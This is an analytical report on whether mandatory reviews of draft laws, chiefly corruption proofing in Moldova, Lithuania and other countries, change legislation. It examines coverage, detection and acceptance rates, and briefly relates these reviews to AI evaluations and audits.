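# Do Mandatory Risk Reviews of Draft Laws Work, and What Does the Record Imply for AI Audits?

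## What is a pre-enactment risk review, and what would count as working?

A pre-enactment risk review is a required examination of a draft law for a defined kind of harm before lawmakers adopt it. The harm may be corruption, an economic cost out of proportion to the benefit, or a breach of human rights. Many governments now require at least one such review, and some require several for the same draft. Defenders expect the reviews to remove harmful provisions, while critics suspect that they mostly add paperwork. The dispute has drawn new interest because legislators have begun to place similar duties on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), which must in some cases assess or test a system before releasing it. Reviews of draft laws have been running for much longer, so there are already statistics, studies and failures to learn from.

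### How a draft becomes law, and where the reviews come in

The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for officials, describes the main steps for a government bill. A department first asks a cabinet committee for a place in the coming session's programme. If it gets one, and ministers agree the policy, the department sends instructions to specialist government drafters, who write and revise the clauses until the department is content. The committee must approve the final text before the bill goes to Parliament, where each House debates it, examines it in committee and votes on the result. Much law takes a shorter route as secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers given to them by an Act. These rules often set fees, time limits and the extent of officials' discretion.

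A government can insert a review at almost any point on this path. In Albania, ministries look for corruption risks while they draft. In Moldova, an outside agency, the National Anticorruption Centre, reviews the drafts. Kyrgyzstan's parliament runs its own screening. British departments must have their impact assessment and human rights analysis ready before the cabinet committee approves a bill for introduction. An early review lets drafters make changes easily, but the text will keep changing afterwards. A later review covers a nearly final text, but by then the political bargains behind it are nearly final too.

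Corruption proofing is a review of a draft or existing law for wording or omissions that could make future corruption easier. Tilman Hoppe's 2014 comparative study for the Regional Cooperation Council, an intergovernmental body in south-east Europe, gives the example of a licensing procedure so complicated and vague that applicants pay to speed it up and officials learn to ask for payment. Hoppe counted thirteen countries with a method for finding such risk factors, eleven of them former Soviet republics.

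Regulatory impact assessment (RIA) is a structured estimate of the costs, benefits and alternatives of a proposed rule, made before the rule is adopted. Radaelli and De Francesco (2010), in *Regulatory impact assessment*, stress that it is mandatory and systematic, and that its depth should match the stakes. An assessment may count only the paperwork a rule creates for firms, or it may estimate environmental benefits and effects on trade.

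Human rights vetting is a legal check of a bill against the rights a state has undertaken to respect. In Britain, the department's lawyers analyse the bill against the European Convention on Human Rights, and the minister in charge signs a statement on compatibility, which goes on the bill's front page. Departments often publish the analysis as a separate memorandum. The UK Parliament lists recent memoranda for the Railways Bill and the Sentencing Bill, among others.

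An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A pre-deployment evaluation looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, for instance by giving the model hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and reports a finding. An auditor may rely on evaluations, and may also inspect records or check whether a company followed its own safety rules.

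### The chain a review must complete

For a review to reduce harm, five things must happen in order. Somebody must review the draft that contains the harmful provision. The reviewer must notice the provision. The drafters or lawmakers must accept the objection. The change must remain in the text that becomes law. And the changed text must do less harm in practice than the original would have.

Three of these steps have standard measures. Coverage is the share of drafts requiring review that are actually reviewed. The detection rate is the share of harmful provisions that the review finds. The acceptance rate is the share of the reviewer's objections that drafters or lawmakers act on. Each step can act only on what the previous step passed on, so the rates multiply.

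An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that a year's drafts contain 100 harmful provisions, spread evenly among them.

| Step | Invented rate | Harmful provisions still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the year's drafts | | 100 |
| In a draft that somebody reviews (coverage) | 80% | 80 |
| Noticed by the reviewer (detection rate) | 50% | 40 |
| Objection accepted (acceptance rate) | 60% | 24 |
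| Change survives to the final text | 90% | 21.6 |

The review prevents about 22 harmful provisions, and about 78 become law. The agency would accurately report an acceptance rate of 60%, and it would report the same rate if coverage fell by half, although the review would then prevent only about 11. If lawmakers accepted every objection, the number prevented would rise from 22 to 36. If the reviewers noticed every harmful provision they read, it would rise to 43. Raising any step to 100% divides the number prevented by that step's current rate, so perfecting the step with the lowest rate always prevents the most.

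Real chains are more complicated, mainly because harmful provisions are not spread evenly across drafts. Moldova, which publishes unusually full figures, shows this at the first step. In the first half of 2014, parliamentary deputies did not refer 144 of their draft laws, although referral was mandatory, and the agency reviewed about 70% of drafts. *Corruption Proofing 2019-2020* (Ioniță and Savva, 2021) found that 24% of government decisions requiring review went without it in 2019, and 30% in 2020. Pandemic urgency may explain part of the 2020 figure, but hardly the 2019 one. The unreviewed decisions included transfers of state real estate, changes to customs incentives and budget reallocations. If drafters with something to hide are more likely to skip the review, a review of 70% of drafts may cover far fewer than 70% of the harmful provisions.

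Detection is harder still to measure, because nobody has a list of the risks reviewers should have found. Hoppe's study for the Regional Cooperation Council reports that Armenian officials screened between 1,500 and 1,700 legal acts in the first nine months of 2011 and found corruption risks in 10 to 15 of them, which is 1% at most. In Azerbaijan, the justice ministry sent back 15% of draft laws with recommendations in 2012. Armenian drafters may write laws with unusually few risks, but it seems at least as likely that the reviewers missed a good deal, because the eight experts whose main task was screening each had to review roughly one act every working day.

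Agencies do publish acceptance rates, since they can compute them from their own reports and the adopted texts. Moldova's rate was 70% for 2016–2018 and 63% for the next two years, according to a United Nations Development Programme summary, *Study on efficiency of anticorruption expertise* (2020). The summary adds that drafters most often fixed easy problems, such as wording and clashes with other laws, and were less consistent about narrowing officials' powers. In the acceptance rate, a corrected cross-reference counts as much as a cancelled land giveaway.

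The Moldovan method is useful here because the agency compares the draft it reviewed with the text finally adopted, so a change that drafters accept and then quietly reverse should show up as a failure. The comparison will not reveal a harmful clause added after the review. Since 2017, as Ioniță and Savva explain, Moldovan drafters have been free to submit a text at any stage, so the version the agency reads can differ from the final law even in its basic concept.

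Another measure is whether the review reduces the harm itself. Hoppe imagines a reviewer who objects that one prosecutor can close an investigation alone and so could sell that decision. The legislature responds by also requiring a supervisor's signature, which puts two people in a position to ask for a bribe. The review has succeeded on every earlier measure, but it may not have reduced corruption.

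Few studies follow the chain this far, and the Moldovan attempt is weak. Ioniță and Savva point out that reviewers flagged a risk of swindling in 72 drafts in 2020, up from 25 the year before. They add that swindling ranked third among the offences in the agency's criminal cases in 2020, with 97, after not appearing in the 2019 statistics. But drafts written in 2020 can hardly have caused many of the crimes recorded that year. The two figures may have risen together for another reason, such as the pandemic or a change in how the agency classified its cases.

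### Box-ticking, advice and veto

Box-ticking means completing a required review without affecting what lawmakers decide. It happens when the rate at any one step in the chain drops to zero or close to it, however well the other steps work. A government that reads an objection, answers it and rejects it on a particular bill is not box-ticking, since a review is supposed to allow for that.

Reviews commonly fail because they arrive late. An assessment that arrives after ministers have decided cannot affect the decision, however good the analysis. Alexandra Sinclair makes this point about British regulations that ministers make before the impact assessment meant to inform them is available. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises UK impact assessments, describes a related problem in its *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*. It produced opinions "often to very accelerated timescales"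 after the 2024 election, and it hopes to advise ministers earlier, while the evidence can still inform the decision. Moldova's parliament allows three days for a corruption review of urgent legislation, and the reviewing agency still delivers a report, though a more summary one.

Politicians have an incentive to adopt a review requirement without putting it into practice, so this is probably fairly common. Radaelli and De Francesco observe that adopting a general rule on impact assessment is easy for a politician and sends a welcome signal to business and international organisations. Writing guidelines, setting up oversight and making departments comply is expensive, and the benefits arrive after the next election. Radaelli and De Francesco connect this to "rituals of verification", formal checks that stand in for trust between those who delegate power and those who use it.

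One obvious remedy is to make reviews binding, so that they can stop a provision from taking effect. Corruption proofing is advisory almost everywhere, which means lawmakers may reject the recommendations. Hoppe found no country in which the recommendations bind the national legislature, and one partial exception in Russia, where a local regulation is invalid if it contradicts the expert review. Reviews are rarely binding for a constitutional reason, which is that an unelected office that could block any clause would take over part of parliament's job. Hoppe adds that such an office would itself be a corruption risk.

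Advisory systems can instead have a duty to respond, which requires officials to answer the reviewer's findings in writing and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Moldovan law used to require drafters to publish a table of the objections they had rejected, with their reasons. Under the 2017 rules they are apparently exempt from giving reasons, and Ioniță and Savva's study repeats an earlier recommendation to revise the law. Britain has a milder requirement for environmental law. A minister who cannot state that a bill will keep existing protection intact must say so on its front page, but may still ask Parliament to proceed, according to the UK government's guide. Requirements like these leave the decision with the same people but make an embarrassing choice public.

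### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete set of rates would not show how much reviews prevent, because that depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody observes. There is one reason to think the published figures overstate what reviews prevent and another to think they understate it.

The first is anticipation. Once drafters know that a reviewer will read their text, they may remove a doubtful clause before anyone objects to it. Hoppe expects this wherever corruption proofing becomes routine. Radaelli and De Francesco report a similar suggestion that impact assessment in the United States deters bad rules that would otherwise have become law, though they call the effect difficult to prove. Anticipation leaves no objection to count, so it cannot raise any published rate and may well lower one. If drafters fix innocent mistakes in advance, the remaining objections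 will concern provisions that somebody wants, and the acceptance rate will fall because the review is working.

In Moldova, the agency judged in 2016 that 34% of draft laws promoted private interests against the public interest. The share was 10% by 2018 and 5% in 2019–2020, when the figure covered drafts of all kinds. Ioniță and Savva partly credit corruption proofing, reasoning that people with obscure interests to promote will keep them out of drafts that face review. That is plausible, but the share of government decisions that skipped review rose from 7% to 30% over the same years. Some of those interests may therefore have moved to drafts that nobody examined, a possibility Ioniță and Savva also raise. The agency also adopted a new methodology in October 2017, so the earlier and later figures may not measure quite the same thing.

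The other reason is that many proposals fail for causes that have nothing to do with a review. The British cabinet committee usually receives about twice as many bids as there are places in a session, so a large share of proposed bills never start. In Moldova, the agency treats its objections as accepted whenever a draft is rejected, withdrawn or declared void. The 2019–2020 study similarly counts 1.539 billion Moldovan lei as costs avoided on such drafts. Moldova had three governments in 2019 alone, and drafts were presumably dropped with each change. Sometimes the review did contribute. A bill to expropriate land for access roads to a large arena went no further after the agency warned that it could compromise the public interest. Ioniță and Savva name the warning as one reason among others, but they do not say how much weight it carried, and it may be impossible to find out.

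Radaelli and De Francesco, drawing on the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, describe two usual ways to approximate the missing comparison. Researchers can follow one country over time, or they can compare countries that require the review with countries that do not. The Moldovan figures show how following one country can mislead, since governments, methods and coverage all changed at once. Comparing countries is difficult because countries choose whether to adopt a review, and some adopt it largely for show.

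The invented example shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose that drafters, expecting a review, had already removed 20 harmful provisions before submitting the 100, and that a quarter of the 22 prevented provisions were in bills that would have failed anyway. The review would then be responsible for preventing about 36 provisions, 20 of which would not appear in any statistic. If drafters had removed nothing in advance, it would be responsible for preventing about 16. The agency would report an acceptance rate of 60% in both cases.

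## How does a corruption-proofing review examine a draft law?

All the published figures on corruption proofing depend on a lawyer reading a draft and deciding what counts as a risk. In his Regional Cooperation Council study, Hoppe names Moldova (2001) and Lithuania (2002) as the first countries to legislate for the practice, and says neither had a written method at the time. His chapter on Moldova, however, puts the start there in 2006. The 2001 date probably refers to a Moldovan law on legislative acts that parliament amended in 2006, so Lithuania seems to have begun first, in 2002, when its anti-corruption agency, the Special Investigation Service, started reviewing legislation.

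Moldovan officials drew on Lithuania's example to develop their own method with a non-governmental organisation, the Centre for Analysis and Prevention of Corruption. Moldovan experts later took the method to other countries. South Korea introduced a similar review in 2006. Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Latvia, Armenia and Ukraine had followed by 2009, and Azerbaijan, Albania, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan by 2012. These thirteen countries make up Hoppe's list, and two of them, Lithuania and Latvia, belong to the European Union. Messick (2024), in *Assessing the Corruption Risks of Proposed Laws*, a guide for parliaments, adds Indonesia to the list.

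Much of the literature comes from people who helped to spread the method. Reed (2017), in *Corruption Proofing in Eastern Partnership countries*, compared six former Soviet republics for the Council of Europe. He had earlier co-written a supplement on corruption to Albania's manual for law drafters. Hoppe wrote a Council of Europe opinion on Ukraine's anti-corruption law. Both describe procedures in detail and mostly agree, but their optimism about results needs support from other sources.

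### The Moldovan report form

Reed reprints the form that reviewers at Moldova's National Anticorruption Centre fill in for each draft. The first of its four parts concerns how the draft came about. The reviewer considers whether the author and the type of act are appropriate, and whether the drafters followed the rules on publishing the text and consulting the public.

Next the reviewer compares the draft's declared purpose with its real one. The declared purpose is usually in the explanatory note that accompanies the bill. If the stated aim is to help small firms but the clauses help one large firm, the reviewer records the mismatch. The note can itself be a risk, because courts use it to interpret the law. Hoppe imagines a procurement law that bars officials and their families from tenders in the sector where the official works, with a note that describes the aim as keeping them out of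 tenders run by the official's own agency. A court that relied on the note could narrow the ban to that agency.

Under the next heading, the reviewer sets out which public and private interests the draft would serve, sometimes with a diagram linking politicians to the businesses that stand to gain. Reed advises caution because naming the people behind a clause involves more speculation than analysing its text. He recommends it only for agencies respected enough to withstand accusations of bias.

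At the end of the first part, the reviewer checks whether the note gives adequate reasons for the draft, whether anybody has estimated its cost, and whether a regulatory impact assessment accompanies it. In the first half of 2014, according to Hoppe, the Moldovan agency judged that 35% of drafts lacked sufficient justification. Half of the drafts that would cost money did not specify a source of funding. A quarter of all drafts regulated business and so needed an impact assessment, but only 2% of those contained one.

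In the second part, the reviewer assesses the draft's language, its coherence with other laws, the powers it gives to officials and any threat to human rights. In the third part, the reviewer goes through the text article by article and records an objection, a risk factor, a corruption risk and a recommendation for each problem clause.

The reviewer picks the risk factor, which describes the text, from a standard list of 37. The corruption risk describes what somebody might do with the text, and comes from a list of offences and improper acts such as taking bribes, embezzlement and leaking restricted information. For example, if a clause sets no deadline for issuing a permit, the risk factor is the missing time limit and the corruption risk is that an official will take a bribe to issue it faster. If the reviewer cannot connect a clause to a particular offence, the entry reads "General".

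Hoppe thinks recommendations such as "enhance the accountability of public officials" are too abstract to help. He wants reviewers to supply replacement wording, which drafters can accept more easily. The form ends with the conclusions and then the reviewers' names. Moldovan reviewers enter their findings in software that generates the report and later helps the agency compare the draft with the adopted text.

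### Wording that reviewers look for

Hoppe sorts risk factors into two groups, ambiguity and prevention gaps. Ambiguity is wording or legal technique that allows more than one interpretation. A prevention gap is a missing safeguard, which can occur even in a clear text. In both cases, the usual worry is that someone gains a choice they can make in exchange for a bribe.

Messick illustrates this with two versions of a drink-driving law. In one, a police officer who has reason to suspect a driver "must" give a breath test and "must" confiscate the licence if the reading is too high. In the other, the officer "may" do both. A driver can offer a bribe under either version, but under the first, an officer who ignores a high reading has broken the law, and a supervisor who finds the reading can prove it. Under the second, the officer can claim to have used discretion that the law allows.

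The word "may" can put two laws in conflict. Hoppe imagines a decree under which an agency "may grant asylum" once a refugee meets the requirements, while the constitution gives political refugees a right to asylum. The constitution prevails in theory, but an official can point to the decree, and an applicant without a lawyer may find it easier to pay a bribe. Hoppe would change "may" to "must" in the decree. Reed notes that when conflicting provisions have equal rank, officials can choose whichever suits them in each case.

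When a law sets no deadline, officials can demand bribes for a faster decision even if they have no choice about the outcome. Hoppe's example is a construction law under which an agency decides on a building permit once it has processed the application. Hoppe would add a maximum of three months. A long deadline leaves much of the problem in place. Messick points out that an official with a year to issue a passport can still charge for issuing it sooner. Messick also warns against letting the passport office ask for "any other documents that may be required", because officials could keep asking for more.

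Excessive discretion accounted for 37% of the risks that the Moldovan agency found in the first half of 2014. Conflicting provisions made up 22% and ambiguous wording 14%.

Removing all of an official's discretion would be a mistake. Messick gives the example of a flat ban on hiring relatives, which is easy to enforce but could deprive a public hospital in a small country of one of its best surgeons. Reed adds that a judge needs far more latitude than a tax inspector. Reviewers therefore have to judge how much discretion a job needs, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

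Some laws have clear wording and proper safeguards but still serve one beneficiary. Reed cites a Ukrainian law on leasing land that contained a tax exemption for a single company. He also cites a draft on seaports that gave an organisation co-founded by one private company a monopoly on port software and the right to set its price. A reviewer who only looks for vague words will miss such clauses. Ukrainian experts argue for screening every draft partly because favours can turn up in unrelated laws.

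### The Lithuanian sports fund

The Global Anticorruption Blog's *“Corruption Proofing” Statutes and Regulations* describes a review of fairly ordinary regulations in Lithuania. The country's Law on Physical Culture and Sport provides for a fund that pays for sports projects. A council runs the fund and may appoint outside experts to help evaluate applications. The implementing regulations had to go first to the Special Investigation Service for review.

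The Service pointed out that the regulations did not specify how many experts the council could invite, how it would choose and pay them, or what part they would play in evaluating projects. The regulations also did not require the council to publish information about the experts' contracts. Together, these omissions would have let the council pay generous fees to friends for advice it did not need, though each might look harmless on its own. The Service recommended setting clear criteria for who counts as an expert and how the council selects them, and publishing all the contracts.

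Lithuania does not use the Moldovan form, but the finding fits it easily. The risk factors and corruption risks in the table below come from the Moldovan lists, and the pairing is only an illustration.

| Objection | Risk factor | Corruption risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria for choosing experts | Unclear administrative procedure | Favouritism | Define who counts as an expert and how the council selects them |
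| No set number of experts and no defined role | Duties that allow abusive interpretation | Misuse of funds | None reported |
| No publication of contracts | Insufficient transparency of a public body | Misuse of funds | Publish all contracts |

The second row has no recommendation because the Global Anticorruption Blog mentions no proposed limit on the number of experts or on their fees. Even if the council applied the new criteria and published the contracts, it could still have hired too many people and paid them too much. Correcting this would depend on an auditor, a journalist or a disappointed applicant reading the contracts. The blog does not report whether the drafters made the recommended changes.

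### Who reviews, who must answer and what the public sees

Countries use similar lists of risk factors but differ a good deal in who applies them. The table describes Lithuania and South Korea as of 2014, based on Hoppe, and the other five countries as of 2017, based on Reed.

| Country | Reviewer | Force of the findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | The drafting body, then the justice ministry and other affected bodies | Drafter must take account of "legally valid proposals" | No, but the findings travel with the draft |
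| Armenia | Agency within the justice ministry | Advisory | No |
| Moldova | Anti-corruption agency | Advisory; a working group discusses disagreements | Yes |
| Lithuania | Anti-corruption agency | Advisory; drafter reports back within three months | Yes, linked to the draft |
| South Korea | Anti-corruption commission | Advisory; agency head must explain refusals in writing | Yes |
| Belarus | Centre at the General Prosecutor's Office | Mandatory, with appeal to the same office | No |
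| Ukraine | Parliamentary committee with outside experts; justice ministry for government drafts | Advisory, though a negative finding weighs heavily | Committee members receive them |

Self-review comes earliest, while changes are still easy to make, but the person looking for a bad clause is the same person who inserted it, on purpose or by mistake. Reed and Hoppe both want an outside check as well. Azerbaijan sends the draft to other institutions, whose heads can withhold their signatures if the drafter ignores their proposals. South Korea requires drafters to complete a checklist of possible risks before its commission starts a review of up to 30 days. By 2009, the commission could also call on more than 400 outside experts.

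A justice ministry has lawyers who know how to read a draft, but it belongs to the same government as the ministry that wrote it. An anti-corruption agency is usually more independent and also knows from its other work how officials take bribes. In Lithuania, the agency may begin a review on its own initiative, so it can react to a scandal. According to the Special Investigation Service's *Anti-Corruption Assessment of Legislation*, the president, the speaker, the prime minister, a parliamentary committee or a parliamentary group may also propose one. After the review, the drafter decides whether to improve the text.

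Belarus has the strongest rule on paper because drafters must amend the text to address the findings. They may appeal, but only to the office that houses the reviewer, and the findings are not public. Hoppe did not count Belarus among his thirteen countries and classed its system as crime proofing, a related check that covers all kinds of offences.

To bring in knowledge its own staff lack, Ukraine's committee set up a council of ten paid experts in 2015. The experts, chosen by open competition and financed by a foundation, collect opinions from specialists who work for free. Messick reports criticism that the rules require the committee to review a draft only once, before the first reading, so later amendments can escape review.

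Advisory findings need a response. In 2014, eight of the thirteen countries Hoppe covered required drafters to consider the recommendations, and six required them to report back on what they had done. These were the formal rules, and practice may be weaker. Messick would go further and require a bill's sponsors to publish a response listing the changes they propose. Except in an emergency, neither the committee nor the full chamber could proceed until that response was published.

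Publication rules can also fail to make findings public. In 2014, Ukraine's rules exempted reports that found no risk, so a reviewer could keep a report private by reporting no risk. In 2011, Russia's justice ministry refused to share its findings on draft changes to the procurement law with Transparency International, a campaign group. The ministry argued that it had the right to send them only to the state bodies developing the draft.

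### What the method cannot do

Hoppe believes that corruption proofing is worth the effort, but he acknowledges its limits. A report is the opinion of one or several experts, and a cabinet or parliamentary majority that has taken money for a law is unlikely to abandon it because of a report. The method also hardly fits some bought laws, such as a tax break that a party grants a donor in return for a campaign donation. The corrupt act is already over, and the tax break need not create any opening for future bribes. Hoppe treats such cases as a separate category, but says reviewers should still point them out when they see signs of them.

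Review bodies are also short of expertise and staff. Few reviewers can master both financial regulation and pharmaceutical oversight, and the countries that most need corruption proofing often have the weakest administrations. In Lithuania, five people wrote about 200 assessments a year, most between one and three pages long. Moldova's twelve staff reported on 338 drafts in the first half of 2014, or about one a week each. These workloads leave little time for interviews or tracing who owns a company.

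Other experts can always dispute a recommendation, and the results seem to depend heavily on the reviewer. South Korea's commission identified 2,425 risk factors in 5,534 bills between 2006 and 2010, fewer than one for every two bills. In 2012, the Moldovan Centre for Analysis and Prevention of Corruption recorded 1,127 in 65 drafts, or about 17 each. The drafts differed, and the Centre chose most of the ones it reviewed, but a gap this large probably means that the two bodies were counting different things.

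A review can also give false reassurance. One reader of the Global Anticorruption Blog complained, without giving figures, that countries copy each other's tick boxes and that the resulting approval hampers critics of the law. Hoppe raises a similar concern about reviews of individual government decisions, such as licences and mergers. He would leave these to law enforcement, because a reviewer with little access to intelligence could wrongly clear the people involved.

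Finally, nobody can foresee every way in which people will exploit a new rule, including one the reviewer proposed. In Hoppe's prosecutor example, requiring a supervisor's signature makes it harder for a guilty suspect to buy the end of a sound case, because he now needs two corrupt officials and one honest supervisor can stop the deal. But it also lets two people demand money from an innocent suspect whose case ought to close anyway. Whether the signature helps depends on which kind of bribe is more common, and a reviewer cannot tell that from the text of the law.

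## How often does corruption proofing get risky provisions changed?

It may take years to learn whether a new safeguard reduces bribery, but a reviewer can find out much sooner whether lawmakers adopted it. The most detailed public count of adopted changes comes from the Centre for Analysis and Prevention of Corruption (CAPC), the non-governmental organisation that helped write Moldova's method and continued to review bills itself. *Effectiveness of Corruption Proofing (2015-2016)* (Bostan, Dron and colleagues, 2016) tracks CAPC's objections from September 2015 to August 2016.

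### A year of objections in Moldova

CAPC reviewed only bills that set general rules and seemed to contain corruption risks, which a coordinator picked out from parliament's website. Its experts raised 969 objections to the 75 bills selected, about 13 per bill. By the time of the study, 27 of the bills had become law, parliament had rejected one, a sponsor had withdrawn another, and 46 were still pending. Lawmakers accepted 153 of the 380 objections to the 29 bills no longer pending, or 40%.

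| Subject of objection | All 75 bills | 29 finished bills | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with other laws | 427 | 173 | 72 | 42% |
| Officials' powers | 192 | 71 | 26 | 37% |
| People's rights and obligations | 65 | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| Transparency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Liability | 34 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Oversight | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Wording | 170 | 66 | 29 | 44% |
| Other | 66 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
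| Total | 969 | 380 | 153 | 40% |

The 100% rate for transparency comes from a single objection and the 71% rate for liability from seven, so they are weak support for Bostan and colleagues' praise of lawmakers' openness on those subjects. The three subjects with more than 50 objections each have rates between 37% and 44%, too close to rank.

The study's published percentages also need care because they don't match its counts. The study reports that 33% of objections concerned fit with other laws and 28% concerned officials' powers, but the counts give 44% and 20%. The percentages may use a different base, but the study does not explain one. The counts are the better guide because the figures by subject add up to the totals.

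The study also breaks the subjects down into narrower headings, which suggest that lawmakers were more willing to fix conflicts between laws than to remove favours to private interests or officials' discretion. They accepted 33 of 63 objections that a provision conflicted with another law, but only 3 of 14 that a bill promoted private interests against the public interest, 2 of 10 about duties phrased as "can" or "has the right", and 1 of 6 about missing deadlines. These numbers are small, and one result doesn't fit the pattern, since lawmakers accepted 11 of 23 objections to unjustified exemptions.

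The overall rate had been 49% in 2014. Bostan and colleagues suggest that lawmakers are less likely to accept objections to bills that serve particular interests, and that parliament insisted on its own solutions in banking and criminal law. Moldova was then dealing with a crisis in which a huge sum had disappeared from three banks. One bill protected managers and staff of the central bank and the financial regulator from liability. CAPC objected that other public bodies had no such privilege, but parliament adopted the central bank's version.

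The nine-point drop across 29 bills may mean less than it seems to, because objections to the same bill tend to succeed or fail together, and a few large banking bills could account for much of it. The 40% also includes two bills that never became law. If those two had an average number of objections and CAPC counted every one as accepted, the rate for the 27 adopted laws would be about 36%.

### Official acceptance rates

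Moldova's National Anticorruption Centre, the official reviewer, reports higher rates. Ioniță and Savva give 66% for 2016, 70% for 2017 and 63% for each year from 2018 to 2020. The United Nations Development Programme's summary gives 70% for 2016–2018 as a whole, which matches only the 2017 rate, the highest of the three years.

The agency and CAPC use similar checklists, and Lilia Ioniță contributed to both studies, so different standards probably do not explain the gap between 66% and 40%. The agency reviews government decisions as well as bills, often while the ministry is still drafting them. CAPC sent unsolicited reports to parliament's staff, committees and deputies after the bills' sponsors had already committed themselves. It also chose bills that looked risky and objected to more in each one. Any of these differences could lower CAPC's rate, and the two studies do not provide enough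 information to separate their effects.

Even the agency's own figures for 2020 differ. Its annual report gave 71%, according to *Corruption Proofing of Legislation (CPL) Monitoring and Evaluation Methodology* (Nicolae, 2023), a guide for the Regional Anti-corruption Initiative, an intergovernmental body in south-east Europe. The later study gives 63%. The annual report may have covered fewer finished drafts, but neither source explains the difference.

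The 63% also covers only some of the nearly 3,400 risk factors the agency recorded in 2020. The agency counted 728 as removed. If those were 63% of the cases with a known outcome, there were about 1,150 such cases, or about a third of the total. The rest were presumably in drafts that were still unfinished.

The agency counts risk factors rather than objections, and one objection can contain several. In 2020, deputies proposed emergency measures with an article that required banks to postpone loan payments and also imposed a moratorium on the same payments, without specifying who would apply the moratorium or for how long. The agency made one objection to the article and listed four risk factors. If a drafter fixes such an article, the agency may count four successes.

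The agency also raises the rate by counting dropped drafts as acceptances. Ioniță and Savva do not publish a rate without those drafts, so the size of the increase is unclear. If 15 of every 100 decided risk factors belonged to dropped drafts, for example, the 63 "accepted" factors would include those 15. That would leave 48 accepted out of the 85 factors in texts that became law, or 56%.

Pending cases affect the acceptance rate more in Lithuania. According to Nicolae, the Special Investigation Service examined 385 legal acts in 2020, 191 of them drafts and 194 already in force, and issued 149 recommendations. Lawmakers and ministries had put 41% of the recommendations into law, were reviewing 7%, and planned to consider 32% later. If the remaining fifth were refusals, they had accepted about 68% of the recommendations they had decided on. Lithuania's rate is therefore much lower than Moldova's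 in the published figures, but slightly higher if pending cases are left out of both.

The rate was higher still in Belarus. Reed reports that reviewers at the General Prosecutor's Office found shortcomings in 79 of 996 draft acts in 2016, and that drafters removed them from 64 of those, or 81%. The findings are mandatory, so it is surprising that the rate was not 100%. Reed does not explain what happened to the other 15 drafts, but drafters may have appealed the findings successfully or abandoned the drafts.

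Reed gives conflicting figures for Ukraine. In the text, he repeats a claim by Ukrainian workshop participants that parliament's anti-corruption committee had assessed about 400 acts negatively and that none of them became law. According to his table, the committee had reviewed more than 4,700 draft laws since November 2014, assessed 18% of them (about 850) negatively, and prevented up to 400 acts from passing. Perhaps 400 of the 850 failed, in which case some of the other 450 or so may have become law. Even the 400 could include bills that would have failed without a review.

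### How often reviewers object

A reviewer can raise its acceptance rate by objecting less, so the rate means little without the number of objections. The table below combines the figures above with those already given for Armenia and South Korea. It mixes two measures because some reviewers count the texts in which they find problems, while others count each problem.

| Reviewer | Period | Texts reviewed | Findings |
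|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, justice ministry | January–September 2011 | 1,500–1,700 | Risks in 10–15 texts (1% at most) |
| Belarus, prosecutor's office | 2016 | 996 | Shortcomings in 79 texts (8%) |
| Ukraine, parliamentary committee | November 2014 to 2017 | More than 4,700 | Negative assessment of 18%, possible risks in another 11% |
| Ukraine, same committee | February 2017–June 2019 | 2,623 | 152 texts non-compliant (6%) |
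| Lithuania, anti-corruption agency | 2020 | 385 | 149 recommendations (0.4 per text) |
| South Korea, anti-corruption commission | 2006–2010 | 5,534 | 2,425 risk factors (0.4 per text) |
| Moldova, anti-corruption agency | 2020 | 835 | 3,393 risk factors (4 per text) |
| Moldova, CAPC | September 2015–August 2016 | 75 | 969 objections (13 per text) |

Differences this wide suggest that the figures mostly reflect the reviewers, including their checklists, their workload and how much they think is worth reporting. Moldova and Ukraine offer some ways to test this.

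The same reviewer can report different problems after changing its checklist. In the figures that Ioniță and Savva publish, 15 of the agency's 37 risk factors have no cases in 2016 but 1,033 in 2017, about a quarter of that year's findings. The agency found no gaps in the law in 2016, 311 in 2017 and 468 in 2018. But CAPC recorded 57 gaps in just the 29 bills that were finished by the autumn of 2016, so the agency had almost certainly been filing such problems under other headings or not recording them.

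Comparing two reviewers of the same country's laws gives a weaker result. CAPC made about three times as many findings per text as the agency, but it had chosen bills that looked risky, while the agency's average includes many routine government decisions. That could explain much of the difference, though it can hardly explain why the agency found no gaps in a year when CAPC found dozens.

In Ukraine, the committee gave 18% of drafts a "negative evaluation" and later considered 6% non-compliant. Nicolae takes the second figure from the Council of Europe's anti-corruption monitoring body. The two percentages can be compared only if these are the same verdict, in which case either drafting improved very quickly or the committee became more lenient.

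The figures are more useful for comparing drafts that the same reviewer examined with the same method. In 2020, Moldova's agency reviewed 15 drafts on the pandemic and found provisions that were impossible to carry out in nine. Across all the drafts of that year, such provisions made up only about 2% of the risk factors. This fits what one would expect of laws written in a hurry, mostly by deputies who had less information about the budget than the government did. Comparisons between countries don't hold the reviewer and method constant, so I would put little weight on them.

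A reviewer with a lower acceptance rate can also obtain more changes if it raises more objections. Lawmakers accepted only 40% of CAPC's objections, but that came to about five changes per finished bill. Belarusian drafters fixed 81% of the texts in which prosecutors found shortcomings, but the fixed texts were only about one in 16 of those the prosecutors read. CAPC obtained far more changes per text, although it had chosen its bills for their risks.

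### What an acceptance rate cannot show

An acceptance rate does not show who caused a change. In Moldova, CAPC, the official agency and parliament's own lawyers may all comment on the same bill. If two of them object to a clause and parliament rewrites it, both can count the rewrite as a success. CAPC was not sure that lawmakers had considered its objections. Bostan and colleagues complain that parliament did not publish the summaries in which committees list the proposals they received. They also note that rules appeared and disappeared between readings, often with no indication of who had asked for the change.

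The rate also does not show whether an objection was right. Armenian officials told Reed that findings can never be fully objective, and Ukrainian officials acknowledged that their method sometimes flags provisions that create no corruption risk. Moldovan officials said that reviewers object when a draft conflicts with an existing law, even though the existing law may itself contain a corruption risk. In that case, a drafter who accepts the objection changes a good clause to match a bad one. Conflicts between laws accounted for 33 of the 153 objections that lawmakers accepted from CAPC, more than any other category.

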